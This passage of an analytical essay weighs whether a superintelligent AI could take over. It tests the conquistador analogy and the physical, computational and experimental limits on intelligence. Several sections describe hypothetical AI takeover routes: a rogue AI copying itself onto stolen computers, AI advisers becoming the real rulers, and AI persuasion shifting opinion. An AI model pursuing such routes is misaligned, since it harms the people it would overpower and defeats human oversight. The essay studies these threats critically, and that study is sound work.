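The order of events in Mexico gives each side some support. Cortés found allies and ruled through Montezuma before smallpox reached the capital, but he then lost the city. According to the University of Warwick's *The Conquest of the Mainland*, the epidemic devastated Tenochtitlan between September and December 1520, after the Aztecs had driven the Spaniards out and before the Spaniards came back. It killed Montezuma's successor and many people on both sides of the war. Cortés failed the only time he tried to hold the city without smallpox. He might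 still have won the second time without it, since smallpox also struck his allies and the next Aztec leader seems to have been as able as the one who died.

Kokotajlo at first conceded part of the objection but said his conclusion held at least "in times of chaos & disruption". He later withdrew this concession, saying that he had read three long histories and that his original claims were correct. He had written down predictions before he started reading, and was 80 per cent confident that he would come to think Cortés had more than a 10 per cent chance of winning without disease. After reading one of the books, he judged that the chance was definitely above 10 per cent and possibly above 50. That is enough to support his claim that such conquests are occasionally possible, though it is also compatible with Cortés probably losing without smallpox.

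Afonso is the only one of these conquerors whom disease didn't help, but his case is a limited precedent because he also conquered the least. He captured ports and left the empires behind them in place.

### Allies and Spanish accounts

The book Kokotajlo read first was a classic narrative by William Prescott, an American historian of the 1840s. Historians have since moved so far from it that a review of newer work is titled *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*. Much of the change concerns the sources. The conquerors wrote many of the surviving accounts, and Matthew Restall, who wrote *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, points out that these were often reports of merit, in which a man described his services to the Crown in the hope of a reward. Such a man had good reason to emphasize his own daring and say little about his allies.

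Townsend makes a similar case against the story that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods. In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), she writes that Francisco López de Gómara, Cortés's chaplain and secretary, was one of the first to make the claim in print, in a history published in 1552, though he had never been to the Americas. Her later book *Fifth Sun* adds that Cortés didn't mention being taken for a god in any letter he wrote at the time, according to Globeistan's *Fifth Sun by Camilla Townsend review*. For that book she relied on histories that Aztecs wrote in their own language after the conquest, according to Mexico News Daily's *Fifth Sun, a history of the Aztecs*. Kokotajlo had already rejected the story about gods. But cunning is half of his own explanation, so that explanation is also in doubt if the Spaniards' writings exaggerate their skill.

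The allies matter even more to the argument. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native soldiers at the final assault on Tenochtitlan, so his army was about 99 per cent native. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 soldiers. The two armies were therefore roughly similar in size. The few hundred adventurers who ended up in charge of the winning side did not defeat an empire ten thousand times their size on their own.

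The allies had their own reasons for fighting. Tlaxcala, the most important of them, was an old enemy of the Aztecs, and commenters on Kokotajlo's talk cite Restall's evidence that native peoples themselves looked for partners against their rivals. To Tlaxcala, the Spaniards may have been useful recruits in a local war. After the victory, the Spaniards worked through local nobles and kept the existing tribute system. One commenter on *Predictions questions about conquistadors* even says that the Europeans didn't really conquer these places, because most people were outside their control until much later.

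That goes too far. The Spaniards broke their treaties with their allies, suppressed the local religions and sent people to die in silver mines, and nobody managed to remove them. Kokotajlo replies that for his purposes a people is conquered once it has lost its last realistic chance to drive the invaders out, even if the worst comes decades later. This definition is sensible and arguably the one that matters most for AI.

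The allies also bear on the original objection, because Cortés did need enough power to beat the Aztecs but could borrow most of it after he landed. Kokotajlo accepts this and describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you", where each victory brings in allies for the next one. A force of 500 that doubled with each victory would pass 100,000 after eight. Once a group is strong enough to keep winning, the eventual size of its territory depends more on how much there is to conquer than on how large its advantage was. A commenter compares this to great fortunes, whose owners are not a million times cleverer or luckier than everyone else.

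Such growth also stops, or one empire would have covered the world long ago. Another commenter estimates that large premodern empires rarely exceeded about 60 million people. The Mongol Empire reached about 110 million and then split up within a generation. Messages traveled slowly across it, and distant governors had ambitions of their own.

### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo anticipates the charge of cherry-picking. He argues that three such conquerors from one small region within a few decades can hardly be a coincidence. He adds that there were few chances to fail, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell.

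He guessed that there would be other conquerors like Cortés and Pizarro, and found his third case, Afonso, after about twenty minutes of searching. This is a reasonable test of whether more successes exist, but it can't show how likely success was, because it leaves out those who tried and failed. When someone asked him about failed conquistadors after his talk, he guessed that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

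Several failures are well documented:

| Leader | Year | Men | Place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernández de Córdoba | 1517 | About 110 | Yucatán | The Maya killed about half; he died of his wounds |
| Cortés | 1519 | About 500 | Aztec empire | Took the capital in 1521 |
| Ponce de León | 1521 | About 200 | Florida | Local people drove him off; he died of a wound |
| Narváez | 1528 | About 300 | Inland Florida | Four men reached Mexico |
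| Pizarro | 1532 | 168 | Inca empire | Captured the emperor |
| De Soto | 1539 | Over 600 | South-east of North America | He died in 1542; about half his men got out |

Hernando de Soto is the best test of Kokotajlo's explanation, because he had helped Pizarro capture Atahualpa and so knew the method firsthand. He had the same technology, and more men and horses than either Cortés or Pizarro started with. He kidnapped chiefs as he went, but this didn't win him a colony. Pánfilo de Narváez had also seen what cunning could do, because Cortés had beaten him in 1520.

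It seems fair not to count these men's expeditions as failed conquests of an empire, since they met no empire, but that narrows the lesson to empires. Cortés and Pizarro each seized a ruler whom many people obeyed, though this gave Cortés control only for a short time. The Maya had many small states and no single ruler, and the Spaniards took until 1697 to subdue the last of them. Humanity has no single ruler to seize either, although a few people can give orders to a whole army or shut down a large computer network.

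The record in the Indian Ocean is also mixed. In 1513 Afonso attacked Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea, but failed to take it, so merchants could still send spices to Egypt without passing a Portuguese fort.

The table is not a sound basis for estimating a success rate. Two of the six expeditions succeeded, but all six are famous, and nobody has shown that they are typical. Kokotajlo's rough guess was one or two failures of similar size for each success. His observation that the two great empires both fell at the first attempt is less impressive than it sounds, since that would happen one time in four if each attempt had even odds. The attempts also weren't independent, because Pizarro copied Cortés.

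The example of Cortés is enough on its own to refute the claim that a small group cannot take over a much larger society. But forecasting requires knowing how often such attempts succeed and under what conditions, and the failures are as informative about this as the successes.

### A wider catalogue

The economist James D. Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, written with extensive help from AI, collects far more cases. It describes thirteen ways a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe and matches each with past events that followed a similar pattern. In the first, a more capable agent takes power from everyone else. Miller's examples include Cortés, Pizarro, the Portuguese, the Norman conquest of England and rabbits in Australia. In the second, agents with very different aims all find it useful to acquire power. The examples range from revolutionaries and religious orders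 to cancer cells, which divert the body's blood supply to themselves and evade its immune system.

Miller's catalogue works well for its purpose, which is to answer people who dismiss these worries as fantasy. Some entries also describe a route to power that Kokotajlo's cases don't. In 1644 a Ming general let the Manchus through the Great Wall to help him fight rebels who had taken Beijing, and the Manchus stayed and founded a dynasty. The British East India Company began as a trading firm and came to tax and govern much of India. AI systems could gain power without winning a battle if people hand them control in a crisis, or because they are good at running things.

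The catalogue can't show how likely any of this is, because Miller chose cases in which the pattern had already done serious harm. For example, it includes the Norman invasion of England in the autumn of 1066 but leaves out the Norwegian one that same season. Harald Hardrada of Norway arrived first with a large fleet, and the English king Harold destroyed his army at Stamford Bridge. Less than three weeks later, Harold's tired army lost to the Normans at Hastings. Miller's explanation, that the Normans had better cavalry and organization, may well be right, but including Hardrada would make invading England look much riskier.

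For introduced species such as rabbits, we have more than anecdotes, because ecologists also count the introductions that fail. A common rule of thumb is that about one introduced species in ten establishes itself and about one in ten of those becomes a pest, although the rates for mammals are much higher. Nobody can produce a comparable figure for small groups that try to seize power, because most of those that fail early leave no record.

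Several of Miller's examples also ended badly for the stronger party. A coalition defeated Napoleon, senators murdered Julius Caesar, and Alexander's empire broke up after his death. Miller sees these cases as evidence of how much effort it takes to stop an unusually able strategist. They are equally evidence that people stopped some of these strategists and outlived others.

### From soldiers to software

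The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the conquistadors more briefly, as an example of groups that turned relatively small advantages in science, technology and planning into dominance. It says they did this with no real difference in their brains, and infers that an AI with much larger advantages would do at least as well. This follows only if better thinking can replace the steel, horses and experience that the Spaniards had. Since the two sides' brains were alike, the conquest can't show what a better brain would have added. A review in Lawfare says the book leaves three questions unsettled, including whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity.

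Experience is the hardest of these to replace. Kokotajlo grants that no AI would have taken over a world before, but suggests that greater intelligence might bring the same benefit as experience. It might, since an AI could study every conquest on record. But Cortés also drew on fifteen years of living in the Caribbean, and in Mexico he depended on Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke the Aztecs' language and knew how to deal with their nobles. An AI could likewise rely on people who know things it doesn't, if it can get them to help.

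Cortés's men could also physically guard a prisoner, occupy a building and live off the land, while an AI needs electricity and computers that other people own and can switch off. Until it controls machines that can do physical work, it needs people even more than Cortés needed the Tlaxcalans. Kokotajlo therefore suggests imagining a war between people without AI advisers and people with them, in which the advisers gradually become the real rulers. It is unclear what the people with AI advisers would expect to gain. The Tlaxcalans wanted to be rid of the Aztecs, and they could judge the Spaniards' strength by fighting them first.

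Cortés had a kingdom behind him. He acted without its permission, but he claimed to speak for a distant emperor, which Kokotajlo accepts may have been crucial in getting him an audience. More ships and settlers kept arriving afterwards. A rogue AI would have no such country behind it, but it might get a similar benefit from copying itself onto stolen computers. Losing one copy would matter little, whereas Cortés had to wait for a ship to replace each trained soldier he lost. Copies could also exchange messages almost instantly, avoiding the slow communication that limited empires, though this wouldn't guarantee that they stayed loyal to one another. Kokotajlo expects AIs to coordinate well, but the conquests don't support this, because the conquistadors succeeded while betraying one another.

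Today's defenders also differ from the Inca rulers, because they know about past conquests and can prepare for a threat they recognize in time. Atahualpa walked into Pizarro's ambush with unarmed attendants, and Kokotajlo thinks the Inca rulers would have avoided this and other mistakes if they had known what happened in Mexico. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's rulers knew that Britain had defeated China about a decade earlier. They made concessions, and over the following decades Japan acquired Western weapons and industry without being conquered. Japan had time to catch up because the Western powers weren't pulling ahead too quickly, but an AI that kept improving might leave people less time.

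## Limits that no amount of intelligence removes

The laws of physics, certain theorems and the absence of data would restrict even an AI that kept improving, just as they restrict people, so they are the best candidates for an upper bound on what a superintelligence could do. But a limit can be real and still lie far above anything people have achieved. In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky complains that people hear that something is "bounded" and assume the bound must be a reasonable size. His counterexample is an exploding star, whose power is bounded but still far too great for a fireproof suit to withstand.

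### Energy, heat and light

Conservation of energy means that no machine can give out more energy than it takes in or has stored. We can use this to check whether a solar-powered cell could double in twenty minutes, as some bacteria do on rich food. An algal cell five thousandths of a millimetre across contains about 13 trillionths of a gram of dry matter, which stores about 0.26 microjoules. Full sunlight delivers about 0.02 microjoules a second to a patch of that size. A cell that used all of this light would collect enough energy for a copy in 13 seconds, and one that used 1 per cent would do so in about 22 minutes. So energy alone doesn't rule out such an alga. The limit is much tighter for a dense population. If a pond holds a kilogram of dry algae under each square metre, doubling it takes at least five and a half hours of full sun, even if the cells waste nothing.

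The second law of thermodynamics forbids a machine from running on heat when everything around it is at the same temperature. A submarine can't power itself by cooling the sea, although the sea contains plenty of energy. The law does allow things to build orderly structures if they give off enough heat, as growing plants do.

A related result, Landauer's principle, sets a minimum cost for erasing information. Erasing one bit gives off at least

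k × T × ln 2

of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, calls the cost severe, but a modern AI chip uses something like 10^-12 joules for each arithmetic operation, several hundred million times as much. (Each operation handles many bits, so the true headroom is smaller, but it is still enormous.) The principle also applies only to erasure. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM showed that a computer could in theory carry out any calculation without erasing anything along the way, so Landauer's figure isn't even a minimum cost of thinking.

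No message can travel faster than light. A signal needs at least 57 milliseconds to get from London to Sydney, and at least three minutes to reach Mars. Raye adds that the bigger a computer is, the longer signals take to travel between its parts. But light is more than two million times as fast as the quickest nerve signals, so a computer as wide as a large city could still send a signal across itself in less time than a brain can.

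Other physical limits are even further beyond current technology. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. The fastest supercomputers manage a few times 10^18, and they weigh hundreds of tons. Reaching Lloyd's figure would mean turning the whole kilogram into energy and computing with it, which nobody expects to do. So his limit is sound, but it is almost no help in predicting what computers people will build.

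### Problems no program can solve

The halting problem and Rice's theorem limit a superintelligence as much as anyone else. Raye infers from Rice's theorem that one superintelligence could understand another only by simulating it, which would take at least as much computation as running the original.

The theorem doesn't prevent two AI systems from understanding each other, just as it doesn't prevent chip makers from selling chips that multiply reliably. In 2009 Australian researchers completed a proof that the seL4 operating-system kernel does what its specification requires. They didn't have to run it on every possible input, because they had designed it so that they could prove things about it. Two AI systems that wanted to understand each other could do the same. An AI inspecting a rival that had hidden its workings would be in a worse position. Even then, if the rival always stops after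 a fixed number of steps, its answers are computable, because anyone can in principle run it to the end, though doing so may take far too much computation to be practical.

Raye also relies on a theorem about compression. There are far fewer short descriptions than long strings of bits, so fewer than one string in 500 can have a description at least ten bits shorter than itself. Raye treats the strings as facts about the world and concludes that in fields such as history and ecology we can do no better than list the facts one by one. But the theorem is about strings picked at random from all possible ones, and records of the world are far from random. For example, an ordinary compression program cuts English text to less than half its length without losing a letter.

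### Problems that take too long

Many problems have a solution that a computer could find given enough time. Suppose a plan involves 100 yes-or-no choices, and the only method is to try all of the roughly 10^30 combinations. A computer that tested 10^18 combinations a second would need about 40,000 years, and a computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more choices in the same time.

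Computer scientists put a problem in the class P if it can be solved quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains problems whose answers can be checked quickly in the same sense. A problem is *NP-hard* if a quick method for it would give a quick method for everything in NP. Nearly all experts believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that no NP-hard problem has a quick method, but there is no accepted proof. In November 2026 Basu and Sabin reported talk of AI results too dangerous to publish (*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*), but such rumours don't settle whether P and NP differ.

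AI systems may recently have proved a related limit. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, an internal version of Anthropic's Claude wrote a 70-page paper about the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the permanent is ad + bc. The better-known determinant is ad − bc, and shortcuts make it fast to calculate on grids of any size. The permanent of a 13-by-13 grid has more than six billion terms, and Claude's paper claims that no comparable shortcut exists for it, at least for methods that only add and multiply. OpenAI published a different proof about six hours later, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*.

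Lean, a programming language for checking proofs step by step, accepted Claude's argument, but no human mathematician had checked it when Anthropic released it. NDTV notes that Lean can't confirm that the formal statements match everything claimed in the paper. Neither proof settles whether P equals NP, and even if both are right, they concern only the exact value of the permanent. In 2001, Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a method that estimates the permanent as closely as anyone likes in a reasonable time, as long as none of the numbers in the matrix is negative.

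NP-hardness has a similar gap, because it concerns the worst cases. Finding the shortest tour of a set of cities is NP-hard, yet in 2006 mathematicians found a tour of 85,900 points from a chip design and proved that it was the shortest. They might have failed on other sets of points.

### Protein folding

In Yudkowsky's story, people trapped in a simulation escape partly by working out how proteins fold in the world outside. Sceptics have objected to such stories that protein folding is NP-hard. If each of 100 amino acids in a chain could sit in just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10^47 possible shapes, and trying 10^13 of them a second would take about 10^27 years. Yet many real proteins fold in less than a second, so they can't be trying every shape.

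The mathematical result is about the HP model, a simplified protein with only two kinds of amino acid, one that avoids water and one that doesn't. The chain lies on a grid, with each amino acid at its own point, and the task is to find the fold that puts as many of the water-avoiding ones as possible next to each other. In 1998 two groups proved that this is NP-hard, so unless P equals NP, no quick method finds the best fold for every possible sequence.

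Natural proteins are a tiny and unusual selection of the possible amino acid sequences. As far as anyone knows, cells can't solve NP-hard problems quickly any more than computers can. A protein that needed a million years to find its best shape would be useless to a cell, and natural selection would have eliminated it. So most of the proteins that biologists care about fold easily.

DeepMind's AlphaFold system took advantage of this. In a 2020 contest, its second version typically placed a protein's backbone to within about a tenth of a nanometre, roughly the width of an atom. It had learned from the public archive of measured structures, and it compared each protein with related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together as species evolve, they are probably close together in the folded protein. AlphaFold used clues like this to predict the shape without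 searching through every possible shape.

AlphaFold predicted a protein's final shape but not how the protein folds into it. It was less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, and it usually gave one shape for proteins that switch between several. Some proteins also have long stretches with no fixed shape. AlphaFold did not solve the worst cases of the HP model either, so the 1998 proofs still hold. People who cited those proofs as evidence against the possibility of a success like AlphaFold's were wrong about what the proofs covered.

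### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Chaos limits prediction even when the rules are simple. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about it grow exponentially. AI Impacts illustrates this with an idealized pinball table, where the ball bounces without friction between three disks. Each disk has a radius of 2 centimetres, and the gap between disks is 5 centimetres.

Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that misses the centre by a distance b. It strikes the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, and the bounce turns its path by 2θ. Now suppose b is uncertain by a small amount db. The angle θ is then uncertain by db/(R cos θ), and the direction of the ball after the bounce by twice that. By the time the ball has crossed the gap, its position is uncertain by at least

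2L/(R cos θ) × db.

Since cos θ is never more than 1, this is at least 2L/R × db, or 5 times the original uncertainty. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of at least 5^12, or about 244 million. If it began at 10^-10 metres, the width of an atom, it is now at least 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk.

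AI Impacts treats this as a limit for any intelligence, arguing that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from knowing the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom. But the principle is far less restrictive for heavy objects. For an 80-gram steel ball that crosses the gap in a twentieth of a second, the best compromise between precision in position and precision in speed leaves an uncertainty of about 10^-17 metres. Gravitational-wave detectors already measure mirror movements smaller than that. Quantum mechanics therefore sets the limit nearer to 22 bounces, although heat and vibration would spoil the shot much sooner on a real table.

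| Uncertainty at the start | Bounces before it reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| Width of an atom | 11.9 |
| 10^-17 metres | 21.9 |

The correction nearly doubles the number of bounces that can be predicted, but the main point still holds. Each extra bounce requires measurements five times as precise, so even huge improvements in precision add only a few bounces.

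Yet some people are much better at pinball than others. AI Impacts explains that good players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. They win by keeping the ball out of the chaotic part of the table.

A player who can keep correcting the ball's path also needs much less prediction. If the player can nudge the ball after every bounce and place it to within a millimetre, the error grows to about 5 millimetres by the next disk. That is still a hit, and the next nudge brings the error back to within a millimetre. The ball could stay among the disks indefinitely, even though nobody could predict 12 untouched bounces. Pilots and doctors also adjust as they go. Chaos is a bigger obstacle to plans that can't be corrected once they start.

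Chaos also tends to make details harder to predict than averages. Heninger and Johnson note that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when a guess based on the usual climate does better. Farmers can still use the usual climate to plan. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems even the averages drift unpredictably, so much less can be forecast.

Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate, since precise control over someone requires predicting how they will react. Chaos probably does limit precise, long-term control. But a persuader in conversation can see how the other person reacts to each remark and adjust the next one. The AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested shifted average opinion without anyone having to predict what a particular person would think.

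### Expertise in an unpredictable world

Some writers use limits on prediction as a general argument against powerful AI. They argue that an agent has to consider exponentially more possibilities to see further ahead, so beyond some point extra intelligence is of little use. Kaj Sotala (2017), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that the limits are real but replies that people may be far from them. The argument is also hard to reconcile with how useful human intelligence has been, since people live in the same unpredictable world.

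Sotala looks at where human experts do well. In a 1992 review, the psychologist James Shanteau listed weather forecasters, chess masters and test pilots among the good performers, and stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts among the bad ones. Weather forecasters make the same sort of prediction every day and soon learn whether they were right, while intelligence analysts face a different problem each time and may never find out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein later agreed that expert intuition is trustworthy only if the field has stable patterns and the expert has had plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback.

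An AI would also need both a pattern to learn and practice at learning it. It could learn from more cases than any person, and could practise forecasting on past events whose outcomes it hadn't seen. But practice won't help if there is no pattern to find. Kahneman and Klein say poker and warfare are uncertain but still reward skill, because the best moves reliably improve the odds. A superintelligence that couldn't predict the outcome of a war might still be much better than people at fighting one.

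The forecasting tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock give some idea of the headroom in politics. He scored forecasts of events such as missile tests and wars. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

2 × (1 − p)²,

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5. In the first year the best forecasters scored 0.25, which is what someone would get by always giving 65 per cent to the right answer. The others scored 0.37, equivalent to about 57 per cent.

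Tetlock chose this top group for its results, so some of its first-year lead was probably luck. But in the second year its score improved to 0.07, equivalent to about 81 per cent. The questions may have been easier that year, but the group clearly hadn't just been lucky. Its forecasts 300 days ahead were also more accurate than other people's 100 days ahead, so most people, at least, were well short of the limit. But Sotala notes that the accuracy of political forecasts falls towards chance three to five years out, and nobody knows how much of that decline a better forecaster could prevent.

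### Three frames of a falling apple

The best-known dispute about missing information comes from *That Alien Message*. In the story, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries about one bit a second. The pattern encodes a picture of another universe in about four million bits. New pictures arrive ten years apart, and a world with a great many Einsteins works out most of that universe's physics from the first three.

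Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame and be seriously considering it, though as "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". He accepts that there is a limit on what data can show. On average, one more bit can't rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, and a bit that has no correlation with something carries no information about it. He thinks people are nowhere near this limit. He compares them with an ideal called Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable hypothesis and favours simpler ones. No AI could carry it out in full, because it is uncomputable.

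Most of the about seven million bits in a frame from a basic webcam describe things like the colour of the apple. Counting bits therefore supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to, even though a computer program that states the equations of general relativity would plausibly need only thousands.

In 2023 titotal argued that they include almost nothing about gravity. In Newton's theory, masses attract each other, but two apples dropped side by side don't visibly move towards each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, each accelerates towards the other at about 2.7 × 10^-11 metres per second squared. (titotal's published figure is more than ten times too small, but this doesn't affect the argument.) During a two-metre fall, each apple would move towards the other by about a twentieth of the width of an atom, far less than a light breeze would move it. To measure this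 sort of attraction in 1798, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms and a very sensitive balance, sealed off from draughts.

A system that had seen only the apple could also explain what it saw more simply. The ground might push or pull on everything equally, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10^25 times as heavy as the apple. Telling Newton's theory from Einstein's is harder still, because their predictions near the Earth's surface differ by only about one part in a billion. The evidence that eventually favoured Einstein came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit was shifting by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Then in 1919 astronomers at an eclipse found that the Sun bends starlight by about twice the Newtonian amount. At the end of his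 essay, titotal reveals that its pictures of the apple and grass are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither theory.

titotal is attacking a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made, and says openly that it is his own interpretation. He takes Yudkowsky to mean that the system would give these theories a high probability, whereas Yudkowsky claims only that it would have general relativity under consideration. With practically unlimited time to think, it might. The mathematician Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry before Einstein needed it. Even titotal's accelerating spaceship is close to the idea that led Einstein to his theory, which is that someone in a closed box can't tell steady acceleration from gravity. But the frames couldn't show that the theory was true, and an engineer who needs to rely on a theory has to know that.

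Neither man thinks a real AI would be confined to a few frames of video, since it could read every physics textbook. The dispute matters more for questions that nobody yet has the data to answer. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) gives the example of quantum gravity, for which physicists already have several candidate theories, including string theory, but no experiment has shown which is right. An AI could add another theory and check that it fits existing observations, but somebody would have to make new observations to find out whether it was right. In mathematics, a valid proof settles the question whatever the universe is like, so an AI's success at proving theorems tells us little about how fast it could advance physics.

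Even a large amount of data may lack the information needed to answer a question. Suppose hospital records show that patients who take a certain drug die more often. The drug may be harmful, or doctors may be giving it to the sickest patients. If the records don't include how sick each patient was, more records of the same sort won't show which explanation is right, and someone will have to run a trial.

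### One route and every route

Encryption shows how easily people can mistake a limit on one task for a limit on the goal it serves. In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that a code called the one-time pad is unbreakable. The sender combines each letter of a message with a random letter from a key that is as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, the coded text could stand for any message of that length, so no intelligence could work out the right one. Yet American codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 Soviet messages from that decade, because the Soviet Union had printed some of its pads twice. A spy could also have copied the messages before anyone encoded them.

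Shannon's proof was correct, but it covers only recovering a message from properly coded text. The Americans wanted to read Soviet messages, and there were other ways to do that. Anyone who uses a proof like this as an upper bound on what an AI could achieve also has to show that the AI would need to solve that exact problem. Theorems about computation usually leave other ways open, such as accepting an approximate answer or choosing an easier case. Conservation of energy applies to any method, so this extra step is unnecessary. Every way of growing a ton of algae, for example, has to supply the energy the algae contain.

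Some obstacles also have no way around them. If someone burned the only copy of a letter and everyone who had read it is dead, a superintelligence might make a good guess at what it said, but it would have no way to check.

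## Experiments, materials and time

Many feats that are physically and mathematically possible still take people years, because someone has to grow cells, wait for a delivery, build the machine that makes another machine, or follow patients until some of them fall ill. CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in December 1994 and sent the first beam around it in September 2008. Nobody could have learned its results sooner just by thinking harder. A superintelligence would face waits like these too. People who expect it to transform the world within weeks and people who expect that to take decades disagree mostly about how much it could shorten these waits.

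### The bottleneck formula

A *bottleneck* is the slowest necessary step in a process, and it limits the speed of the whole process, however fast the other steps become. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about machines with many processors. The formula now called Amdahl's law applies equally well to research.

Suppose a project takes one unit of time. A share f of that time goes on thinking, and the rest, 1 − f, goes on experiments, deliveries and construction. If thinking becomes k times as fast, it takes f/k instead of f, while everything else still takes 1 − f. The new total is (1 − f) + f/k, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of

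1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

| Share of time spent thinking (f) | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times | 10,000 times | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |

If thinking takes up 90 per cent of a project's time, making it 10,000 times faster makes the project only about 10 times faster, because the other 10 per cent takes as long as before. If thinking takes up 99 per cent, the project goes about 99 times faster. The speedup therefore depends heavily on the share of time spent thinking, which nobody has measured well for a whole science.

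The formula assumes that the thinking and the other work happen one after the other, and that better thinking leaves the other work unchanged. The second assumption is the controversial one. If good planning also cuts the time for experiments and construction by a factor of m, the first term shrinks to (1 − f)/m. With f at 0.9 and k at 10,000, cutting that time tenfold raises the overall speedup from 10 times to 99. Once thinking is very fast, speeding it up further adds almost nothing, and further gains depend almost entirely on m.

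### Where the figure of 10,000 comes from

Yudkowsky and Soares say that machines could think 10,000 times as fast as people, a figure they derive in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A transistor, the basic switch in a computer chip, can flip at least a billion times a second. Even a fast neuron fires only about 100 times a second. If a machine needs 1,000 successive flips to do the work of one firing, it can do the work of a million successive firings a second, which is 10,000 times the neuron's rate.

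The figure of 1,000 covers only steps that must happen one after another, since a machine can use as many transistors side by side as its builders can afford. Showing that a neuron does far more than 1,000 operations' worth of work therefore doesn't refute the figure unless those operations must happen in sequence. The figure also leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares say there is no consensus on how much computation that takes, but they would be surprised if it needed well over 1,000 steps in a row. They also assume that someone has already worked out how to make transistors think as people do. They offer the number as a lower bound on what physics allows, not as a forecast.

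Existing systems are much slower than that. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, estimated in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that they worked at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, since they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. If a page has 500 words, they write 25 words a second, so a chip that ticks a billion times a second ticks about 40 million times for every word it helps to write. Engineers could probably reduce that number a great deal. But this would barely speed up a project that is 90 per cent thinking, because the table gives a speed-up of 9.2 times at Amodei's higher figure and 10 times at Yudkowsky and Soares's. The difference matters only in fields where almost all the work is thinking.

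### Replacing experiments with thought

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that bottlenecks exist. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of the supplement, they describe a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast.

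They then argue that the comparison is too pessimistic, because a fast thinker would look for ways to shorten or avoid the slow steps. At 10,000 times human speed, an AI could do about 190 years of human thinking while waiting a week for a cell culture. It might find the answer in existing data, or think of a quicker test. It could run many rough tests at once in place of one careful one, or combine several experiments and separate the results afterwards. It could also design equipment that runs the experiments faster, or skip the test by building something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right.

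Some of these methods already work. Engineers have trained robots in simulation, sometimes without any real-world practice. They can do this because they understand the mechanics of a moving leg well enough to simulate it, but nobody can yet simulate a human liver that accurately. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare ordinary programmers, who try things and fix what breaks, with the engineers of space probes, who spend far longer getting the design right because each launch is so expensive. The comparison shows that careful thought can replace test flights, but not that it can replace testing altogether, since those engineers also shake their probes on vibrating tables and bake and freeze them in vacuum chambers before launch.

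Their historical examples are mixed as well. The Human Genome Project, which set out to read all of a person's DNA, finished in 13 years instead of the planned 15 and cost $300 million less than its $3 billion budget. Researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. This is a good example of people working to remove a bottleneck, but they saved only 13 per cent of the planned time, and the planners had been counting on better machines from the start. The later history supports the argument better. A laboratory can now read a human genome in about a day for under $1,000, though engineers had to spend many more years building and testing machines to make that possible.

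Yudkowsky and Soares also say that it took eight years for anyone to test general relativity on new data, and that the wait held up no real progress because the theory already explained Mercury's orbit. The eight years seem to run from 1911, when Einstein predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by about half the true amount. Rain spoiled an attempt to check this at an eclipse in 1912, and war and clouds spoiled others in 1914. In 1915 he completed the theory and got the right value without any new measurement of starlight. That supports their argument, since more thinking corrected the mistake. Yet even Einstein had kept to a wrong number for four years, and an engineer who relied on it in 1912 would have built something faulty.

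### How much intelligence helps

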